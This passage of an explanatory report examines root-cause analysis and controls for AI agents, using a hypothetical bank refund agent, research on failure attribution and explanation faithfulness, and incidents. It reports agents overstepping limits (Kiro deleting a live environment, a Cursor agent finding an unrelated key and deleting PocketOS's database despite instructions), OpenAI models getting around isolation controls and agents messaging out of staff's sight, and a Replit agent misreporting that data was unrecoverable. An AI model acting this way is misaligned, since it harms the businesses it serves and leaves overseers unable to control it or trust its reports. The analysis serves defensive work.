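| Reused outputs passed the habit on to later models | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's training examples | The words may have had little effect there, or come from elsewhere |

The second link would be easy to test. Staff could take a high-scoring answer, replace "goblin" with "glitch" and score it again. If the score fell in most cases, the word itself would be raising the reward. Testing the third link would take more compute. OpenAI could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the Nerdy reward is present, then count mentions of goblins in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. A smaller model might be enough. OpenAI reports neither test.

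It does report a measured result for one intervention, with mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking falling after the Nerdy personality was removed. This confirms that the prompt brought out the words but shows little about how the model learned them. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data for later training, but it gives no results that separate the effects of those two steps.

Removing the reward could not have fixed the existing models, because the changes it had made to their parameters remained. The fee program stopped making its mistake as soon as the programmer moved the comparison, because it ran that line again for every transfer. A learned habit goes away only if somebody retrains the model, and the new training data may contain the habit.

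Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested under controlled conditions whether such a habit can spread. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins, and to show three other behaviours, each time under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how often the behaviour appeared under other prompts. The goblin habit spread widely when it was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed confined to the training prompt when it was trained under some of the others. The more the training prompt changed the model's internal state from its default, the less the behaviour tended to spread, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

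The model's history also mattered, because behaviours taught under particular prompts spread further when the researchers had first trained a different behaviour with no special prompt. This supports OpenAI's third link by showing that such spreading can happen. It also suggests that the reward was only part of the cause, since the rewarded behaviour might have stayed within the Nerdy personality in a model with a different history. The experiment used examples to imitate instead of rewards, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it can't show what happened inside GPT-5.4.

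### Tracing a behaviour to training data

OpenAI had an unusually easy symptom to search for, because a computer can count goblins. An investigator who wants to know why a model flatters people has no such keyword. Data attribution tries to fill this gap by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The classic formula is

influence of example m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here ∇ℓₘ is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the model worse at example m, so training on the example pushes them the opposite way. ∇φ is the direction that makes the behaviour more common. An example has a positive influence if training on it pushes the parameters in that direction. H describes how the total training error curves around the final parameters, and H⁻¹ corrects for that curvature. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to compute for a language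 model, and researchers approximate it. Even so, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that existing methods struggle with models of modern size.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) checked such estimates by retraining. A 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a wider set of questions were then misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. The researchers removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 random variations each time. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

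The estimates therefore contain real information, but no small group of examples was the root cause. Even without more than a thousand of the worst examples, the model still behaved badly in two out of five answers. Removing the 20% of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate of bad behaviour, so reading the data for the most harmful advice would not have helped much either. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a supplier can't assume that a data fix found on one model will work as well on another.

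A bank that rents its model can't use data attribution, because it has no access to the training data, but it can apply the same retraining test to a model it fine-tunes itself.

### Looking inside the model

Investigators with access to a model's parameters can also use activation patching, in which they run the trained model but replace some of its intermediate numbers with those from the model before training. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the replaced numbers helped to produce it. Zhao and colleagues did this with the goblin models. Where the habit had stayed tied to one prompt, restoring the old numbers at the position of that prompt greatly reduced it. In the model whose habit had spread most widely, the numbers that mattered were at the marker that opens every answer.

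This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed something and watched the result. It shows which part of the model's calculation produces the behaviour, which could help somebody suppress it. To find which reward or example taught the behaviour, an investigator still needs the training records.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

For many agent failures, investigators need to answer a simpler question, which is which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. In principle they can find this in the log, but the log can be long, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that it may contain no error message at the point of failure.

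Researchers have had modest success using language models to find the step that caused an agent's failure. On Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, the original accuracies at naming the exact step were 25.5% and 8.8% on its two parts, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of longer ones (29 steps on average).

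Zheng and colleagues also studied seven much smaller models by training a probe, a simple formula, to pick out the failing step from each model's internal numbers. On the short runs, the probes were right 37% to 48% of the time, while the same models' written answers were right at most 24% of the time. A model can therefore hold information about a failure that does not appear in its answer. Training a probe requires a collection of past failures with known causes, which few banks have.

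Real tasks can be even longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In the median run, 48 more steps followed the decisive error. The best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and a new one, which checks whether an error was already present in earlier instructions, found it in 24.1%. In 37.4% of runs, the new method came within five steps of the error, so an investigator could find it by reading the eleven steps around the method's suggestion. These tests used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

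High scores on other benchmarks may be weak evidence that a tool can find the cause of a failure. In Who&When Pro, a model has to find an error planted in a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, the agent's written reasoning always stopped around the planted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 58.8%. A bank that wants to test such a tool should use its own past failures rather than planted ones.

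The bank can improve its chances by keeping better logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, gave the same tool full records of each run, then took away each agent's inputs and the description of the system. Accuracy at finding the step fell from 30% to 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step to see whether the outcome changed raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. So storing each agent's inputs mattered more than being able to replay the run.

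### When investigators disagree about the cause

People do not always agree on the decisive step either. Before experts settled the labels in *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators could each mark several steps as causes. Of the steps marked, 16.2% were chosen by all three annotators and 56.1% by only one.

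Other annotators agreed much more. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.91 for failures on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and 0.67 for longer programming tasks. The complaints agent's work is closer to the customer-service tasks, so the bank's investigators may agree most of the time.

Some disagreement comes from differing definitions of a cause. Suppose the maker agent proposes a refund for a fee that the customer never paid, and the checker agent approves it. *LongRCA Bench* defines the cause as the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, which would be the maker's proposal. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, which would be the approval if the checker's job was to catch such errors. Both definitions are sensible, but they would lead the bank to repair different agents.

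### Asking the system why

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the bank could store the agent's reasoning with every decision for investigators to consult. This explanation is useful to them only if it is faithful, and a plausible explanation may not be. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that describes the actual causes of the output in the model's computation.

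Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that models sometimes wrote that the question contained no hint. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes cases where a model made a mistake in its written reasoning but corrected it internally, so the right answer followed incorrect written steps.

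Explanations still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models predict how another model would answer related questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones fixed about a third of the wrong predictions. These findings are compatible because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well and still omit the odd influence that caused a particular failure, which is usually what an incident investigator is looking for.

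The bank should therefore test the agent's explanations. If the agent writes that it refunded €45 because the customer had been with the bank for 20 years, the investigator can change 20 years to two months and replay the complaint. With 100 replays of each version and a refund rate near 50%, the rate has to change by about 14 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the rate hardly changes after many more replays, the stated reason was not the real one.

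A model's explanations of its own behaviour are even weaker evidence about its training. For example, a model that learned to mention goblins has no record of the rewards that taught it to, so anything it writes about those rewards is a guess unless its training data or prompt contains the facts.

### Was there ever one root cause?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control over how the parts work together, and can happen even when every part works as specified. Any chain of events can be traced further back, so the "root" is wherever the investigator chose to stop. Sidney Dekker, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), described organisations that drift towards an accident through small decisions, each reasonable at the time. On this view, only the weak form of root-cause analysis, which looks for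 a single defect, fails for learned systems. In a stronger form, investigators look for the conditions that combined to produce the failure and the controls that should have stopped it.

Anthropic's 2025 bugs fit this view well, even though each had a removable defect. Fixing the three defects ended the decline, but the defects alone don't explain why it lasted for weeks. Insensitive evaluations, limited access to conversations, a workaround removed too early and a failure to link complaints to recent changes also prolonged it. An investigation that stopped at the compiler defect would have left these problems in place for the next bug.

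The goblin case also fits this pattern. The Nerdy reward contributed, but so did the reuse of outputs as training examples, the lack of a routine check for verbal habits, and a schedule that started training one model before staff understood the previous one. OpenAI could improve the last three without proving that the reward caused the behaviour. It reports that the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour.

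But the safety-science reply leaves part of the difficulty in place, because investigators still need evidence that each condition they list contributed. For Anthropic's bugs, engineers could usually get this by reversing a change and watching the failure rate. For the goblins, checking the reward in the same way would take another training run, and testing every combination of four conditions would take 16. Without such checks, investigators may list whatever conditions they already disapproved of. Learned systems therefore weaken the stronger form of the method as well, because testing its claims can require retraining the model.

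A customer is in a worse position than either company. If the complaints agent had picked up a habit from its supplier's training, the bank could see and measure the habit but could not look for the reward behind it. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from several firms deal with each other, failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The evidence may also be spread across those firms.

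### Closing an investigation without a cause

An incident form usually has one box for the root cause, and staff who must fill it in will record their best guess as a finding. The bank could replace that box with a short list of suspected conditions. For each condition they test, staff would record what they altered, how the failure rate changed, and how many replays they ran. Untested conditions would stay on the list as suspicions.

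The bank also needs a rule that lets it close the incident without a full explanation. It can close the €45 refund case once the failure rate has fallen below an agreed limit and the payment software blocks any refund larger than the fee. The bank then adds the original complaint and close variants to its permanent test set, because a new model may behave the same way, as GPT-5.5 did.

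## Which controls still work without redesign?

A block on refunds larger than the fee works whether the agent misread a policy, changed after an update or was persuaded by a customer. This suggests that an old control still works if it limits what a system can do and doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the system will do.

A spending cap still works without redesign because it limits spending however the component behaves. Acceptance tests and change reviews are less reliable when a component's behaviour varies, because they are meant to establish in advance how it will behave.

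| Control | For the complaints agent | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access (only the permissions a job needs) | It can read the customer's account and propose refunds | Somebody sets the permissions correctly |
| Separate credentials | It has its own account, not an employee's | No other key lies within its reach |
| Hard transaction limits | €50 per refund, and a daily total | The limits are in the payment software |
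| Reconciliation against an independent record | Every night a program matches refunds to fees in the ledger | The agent can't write to the ledger |
| Backups out of reach | Copies of the records belong to a different account | Staff have practised restoring them |
| Rollback | Staff restore last week's prompt and model version | The supplier still offers that version |
| Logging | The software records every action | Somebody reads the log |
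| Emergency stop | One switch sends all complaints to staff | Somebody notices the problem in time |

Access limits, separate credentials and caps take effect before a loss. The rule is less reliable for the other five controls, which mostly take effect afterwards.

### The Kiro outage

The Kiro outage began in mid-December 2025, when engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the coding agent make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter described the result. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS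 would normally require.

In its February 2026 reply, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the news site The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

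The two accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but both support the old controls. If Kiro chose badly, a role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped it. If the role was too broad, that is the mistake the bank's rule of least privilege is meant to prevent. A second approver would probably have helped too, because a colleague can tell what "delete the environment" will do by reading it, which is true of few changes to a learned system.

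In its reply, Amazon doesn't mention the deletion or the missing second approval that the Financial Times reported, and it calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. Amazon told CRN in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. But Amazon doesn't explain whether the engineer had switched this off or had approved the deletion. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a "peer", or whether the new rule covers an agent's access. If the peer could be another agent, both might well make the same mistake.

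An outage that could happen with any tool may still be more likely with some tools than with others. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that management had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro. At that level of use, some outages would involve Kiro even if it were no riskier than the alternatives. To find out whether it is riskier, Amazon would have to compare outages per thousand changes made with and without the agent, and neither side gives those figures.

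### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database to an agent on 24 April 2026. PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, both published first-hand accounts.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes an incident that began with a routine task in a test copy of the company's system. When a credential didn't match, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but the key could also delete volumes. The deletion took 9 seconds and destroyed live data. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive steps without a request,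 so Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory.

Crane wrote that every Railway key effectively gave full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower keys existed, some restricted to a single project, but conceded that the process for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious. Whichever account is right, this key had far more access than its job needed.

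Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions that programs made through its API took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. It now also delays the deletion of backups, which had disappeared from the customer's view along with the volume.

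The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The company reopened with that copy and rebuilt recent bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, its payment processor. This reconciliation was possible because those records were stored outside the deleted volume. Comparing Stripe's records with the restored database also revealed new customers whom Stripe was still billing but who were missing from the database. Two days after the deletion, PocketOS got its data back from a disaster copy that Railway had kept at another site, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.

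Most of the controls in the table were missing at PocketOS, so the case is better evidence of what happens without them than of how well they work. The offsite copy was in place and worked, but Railway's safeguards don't cover every kind of data loss. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a command inside the database asked Railway for the same kind of recovery. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios", since its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. A bank therefore needs backups that cover each way its data can be lost, and should test the restore for each.

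### Advice that needs no permissions

Restricting an agent doesn't help when a person carries out its advice. Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026, one of which drew more than 22,000 user reports, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Financial Times reported that an internal note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage. The note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as partly blaming new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

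Amazon denied introducing any such requirement. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, taking permissions away from the tool would have changed nothing, because the engineer already had access to the live system. Amazon says its systems let one team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. The limit therefore has to apply to the action, whoever takes it. The bank's €50 cap should also apply to an employee who approves refunds on the agent's advice, with a separate route for larger refunds.

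The disputed approval rule would have been a different kind of control. It would have relied on a senior engineer to read a proposed change and predict what it would do, and that engineer might have trusted the same outdated wiki page.

### Limits that agents get past

A limit can be in place and still fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure despite controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around these controls, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to test their full hacking ability, so the case is weak evidence of how often a customer-service agent would escape. But it does show that the sorting rule needs a condition, which is that someone must find the ways around a limit before the agent does,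 even though nobody has to predict what the agent will do.

When the agent at PocketOS lacked a permission, it looked for another key, whereas an employee would usually have asked for access. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses this problem. It is voluntary guidance from three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and is written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It keeps familiar measures such as least privilege, lists of permitted network connections and a way to shut agents down quickly, but tells organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It also recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, with AI attackers used only where a stray action couldn't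 harm a critical system.

Software that enforces a limit can have bugs. Cursor has a mode that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until a person approves its plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the failure to a critical bug in how that mode enforced its restrictions. Railway's built-in agent is also supposed to hold destructive changes for the user's review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the agent had replaced a database and its disk with empty ones while investigating a connection error. Nobody has confirmed that report.

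The complaints agent is easier to confine than a coding agent because its job requires few tools. A coding agent can usually read files and run commands, so it may find an access key that somebody left behind. An agent that can only look up one customer and propose one refund has no way to search for one. Where a job allows it, the bank should leave a tool out instead of supplying it and forbidding some of its uses.

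### Faster than the people watching

An emergency stop still works without redesign because staff can use it without knowing why a system is misbehaving. OpenAI's arrangements for research models, published in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, include a stop that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of the order.

The stop works by withholding permission. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to a central program. When the job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if it may not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if the central program goes down. The bank could copy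 this by sending every complaint to staff whenever its own stop system fails. Customers would wait longer, but the agent would not run unsupervised during the failure.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to intervene. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and stops the run if staff can't clear the alert in that time. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. These are OpenAI's figures for its own research, and most customers will be slower. The agent at PocketOS needed only 9 seconds, so an alert that took the full 30 minutes would have come too late to stop it.

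Suppose a fault makes the complaints agent issue a €50 refund every second. If an alert came after 30 minutes and a stop took effect 35 seconds later, the bank would lose €91,750. Even if the bank ordered the stop at the first payment, it would lose €1,750 before the stop took effect. If the payment software limits the agent to €4,000 a day, the payments end after 80 seconds even if nobody is monitoring them. The bank therefore has to rely on the automatic limit for fast failures, and can use the stop for slower ones and for harms that nobody thought to limit.

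Stopping a model also affects only what it does next. Blocking further output won't by itself end a script the model has already started, and it won't recover a payment the model has already made.

### Actions that stay done

Rollback has a similar limit. It restores an earlier version of a system or its data, but it does not reverse effects outside the system. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, users had already received its advice. If the bank restores last week's version of its agent, customers will still have the wrong refunds and the letters.

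Rollback still works well when all the damage is inside the system. A Replit agent that deleted a live database during a freeze also reported to its user that the data could not be recovered. According to a blog post by Vanlightly, the user tried a rollback anyway and got the data back. Staff should therefore follow a recovery procedure they have practised, regardless of the agent's assessment of whether it will work.

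The bank can make some permanent actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds each refund for 48 hours, as Railway now does with deletions, staff can cancel a bad batch before any money leaves. Customers then wait two days for their money, so the bank might hold only unusual refunds, such as a second one to the same customer within a week. The delay helps only if somebody checks the refunds during it, because a wrong refund may go unnoticed for months, unlike the loss at PocketOS, which was obvious at once.

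Nightly reconciliation can do part of that check. A program compares the agent's refunds with the bank's ledger, which the agent can't edit, and lists every refund without a matching fee, every duplicate and every promised refund that never went out. It finds these errors whether a language model, a clerk or a software bug caused them. It won't find an undeserved refund of a real fee, because the two records agree, so staff must continue their random reviews.

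One long-standing weakness of logs is that people may not read them. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had left each other notes on a messaging board for months without employees knowing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it had been closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads".

The newer weakness of logs is that they record what an agent did but not why. When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. This may be true, but the agent produced the explanation after the event, and it needs the same testing as any other explanation a model gives. The logged command was more useful because it identified the key and the deletion, which was enough for Railway to see what to change without knowing why the agent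 had acted. Logs are therefore still good evidence for repairing limits, even when they don't explain an agent's behaviour well enough to repair it.

Logs have to show who acted. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a person's command line. If the bank's agent uses an employee's account, the bank's log likewise won't show which of them acted, so separate credentials are worth having even where the permissions are identical.

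### Letting the model propose and a program decide

Some systems are built around the distinction between proposing an action and having the authority to carry it out. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes one for payments and other financial transactions. At the bank, such a system would work as follows.

1. The agent fills in a structured proposal, such as a refund of €2 to a named account for a fee charged on 3 March.
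2. A separate program with fixed rules checks the agent's identity, the current policy, the limits and any approvals. The agent's reasoning plays no part in the decision.
3. If the proposal passes, the program issues a signed permit that covers only this proposal, works once and soon expires.
4. The payment software checks the permit against the payment before it sends any money. If someone has changed the amount or the recipient in the meantime, the two no longer match.

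The researchers tested a prototype on 36 simulated attacks, including excessive amounts, swapped recipients, missing approvals and attempts to use one permit twice. An agent with direct access to payments let all 36 through. A second design, which checked the rules beforehand but did not tie that check to the payment that followed, let 20 through. The full design let none through, and all three accepted the eight legitimate requests.

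The test used no language model, and the researchers chose the attacks themselves. They point out that a mandatory check should give a score of exactly zero. The result therefore confirms that the prototype enforces its rules, but it can't show how the prototype would fare against attackers who study it. The 20 is more useful to the bank, because many firms might consider a check before payment sufficient.

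Separation limits the damage from a bad decision but does not make good decisions more likely. Even a perfect version would allow an undeserved refund that met every written rule. Gong and colleagues restrict their design to rules that can be written in code, and leave judgements about the model's fitness and the bank's policy to people.

### What the official catalogues have reached

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays. Each overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. "Super intelligence" here means AI of any kind. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 after an executive order directed federal agencies to use the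 term.

NIST's work on control overlays for AI is at an early stage. The newest overlay text on the project's page is still an annotated outline for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (January 2026). The outline set a target of mid-2026 for the first public drafts and 2027 for the finished series. The volume on agents is planned last, although access limits matter most for agents.

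A bank can start with existing controls. NIST, NSA and CISA expect agents to hunt for security flaws, but their guidance still refers readers to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework for least privilege, network limits and shutting an agent down. The guidance mostly adds advice on how rigorously to test those controls and which extra routes to close, such as unintended channels between agents.

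Bank supervisors also consider what a system is allowed to do. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, suggests to its examiners that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

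## Does model risk management already cover these gaps?

A banker could object that the complaints agent shouldn't be compared with the fee program. For decades, banks have used formulas that estimate from past loans how likely an applicant is to default. Nobody wrote those estimates down case by case, they go out of date when the economy changes, and they are always partly wrong. Banks manage these formulas through model risk management, a separate discipline that in the US followed 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. If that discipline already covers learned systems, a bank may only need to add the agent to its list of models.

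### How a bank manages a credit formula

Suppose the bank builds a formula to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, describes the usual steps.

Staff enter the formula in an inventory, with enough detail for others to understand its risks. They then rank its importance by how much of the bank's business its output affects and how the bank uses that output. A formula used to decide mortgage applications gets closer scrutiny than one used to forecast how much cash a branch needs.

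Before the bank uses the formula, validators examine its design, assumptions and data, and test it on borrowers whose data its developers did not use. The agencies call this scrutiny "effective challenge". It requires people who know enough to criticise the formula, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed.

Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what happened. If the formula gave 2,000 borrowers an average default risk of 4%, about 80 should have defaulted. If the estimates were right and borrowers defaulted independently, 110 or more defaults would occur less than once in a thousand times, so a bank that saw 110 would conclude that the formula is too optimistic. Monitoring continues this check while the formula is in use, and also covers changes in the bank's products, clients and market. The bank can then recalibrate the formula, rebuild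 it or apply an overlay, which is a manual correction such as adding one percentage point to every estimate.

These steps deal with most of the seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Part of the discipline that helps | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour changes only with a recorded change | Monitoring | It can reveal worse performance even if nobody recorded a change |
| 2. A reviewer can judge a change by reading it | Validation | Validators can test the formula and compare it with others |
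| 3. A passed test would pass again | None directly | The same applicant always gets the same estimate, so nobody had to repeat a case |
| 4. Test conditions represent conditions of use | Validation, outcomes analysis, monitoring | Validators test on later periods, and staff watch for new kinds of client |
| 5. Two checkers fail separately | Effective challenge, review of combined risk | Independent people review the formula, and staff look for formulas that share data or assumptions |
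| 6. A failure is a visible event | Outcomes analysis, monitoring | A lasting deviation beyond a set threshold is enough to prompt action |
| 7. A failure has a removable defect | Overlays, recalibration | Staff can correct the output without finding a defect |

The objection is therefore strong. When the claims assistant got worse, staff had no event to report. A team used to credit formulas would have expected performance to decline eventually, set a threshold in advance and tightened the assistant's limits when performance crossed it. Only the third assumption has no counterpart in model risk management, and repeated runs can fill that gap.

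### US regulators leave generative AI out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI.

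The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the definition of a model is also narrower than in 2011. A model is now a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count. The guidance therefore covers the credit formula and a fraud detector that scores payments. It doesn't cover the fee program, which follows a fixed rule, or the complaints agent, which is generative. Even without the exclusion for generative systems, the agent might not have qualified, because a letter granting a refund isn't a quantitative estimate.

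The agencies' reason, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats, is that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance consists of broad, non-binding principles, so this reason is weaker than it would be for detailed rules. The agencies won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

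American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the exclusion but offers a better argument for it, accepting that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. It objects that the agencies removed a framework that didn't fit without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its agents, and the bank now has to work out the answer by itself.

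A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the exclusion does not relieve banks of the duty to manage these risks. The agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for anything outside the guidance. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, likewise said in May that she expects other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. But those practices include the controls whose assumptions learned systems break. The exclusion therefore leaves banks relying on controls that mostly do not account for drift, instead of on model risk management, which does.

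In April the agencies promised to ask "in the near future" for public comments on model risk management and banks' use of AI. Seven months later they did not appear to have done so. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners that ties the strictness of controls to the consequences of failure. According to a footnote, the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance covers the rest. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank doesn't have to define a separate risk appetite for it.

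Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports the OCC's view that some principles of model risk management may be useful for generative AI, but that banks may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The reasons include nondeterminism, rapid change and reliance on suppliers who update their models continuously. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. These sensible changes cover the third assumption, which the April guidance does not, but they are optional because the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

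Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The November framework supports that view, since it mostly extends existing practice. Each bank now largely decides whether to apply model risk management to its agents.

### Britain and Singapore keep it in

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, set out its own approach in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the harm when a model performs poorly.

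The PRA counts a system as a model even if its output is qualitative, and SS1/23 as published does not exclude generative AI. The complaints agent could therefore fall under SS1/23. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying parts of model risk management to important calculations that follow fixed rules, so even the fee program might get some of the same scrutiny.

Singapore has gone further by writing guidelines for AI as a whole. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed the practices of selected banks in 2024. It found that they were building inventories of their AI and ranking uses by importance. Most kept generative AI to limited roles, such as helping employees with internal work. When suppliers disclosed too little about their AI, some banks did extra testing themselves.

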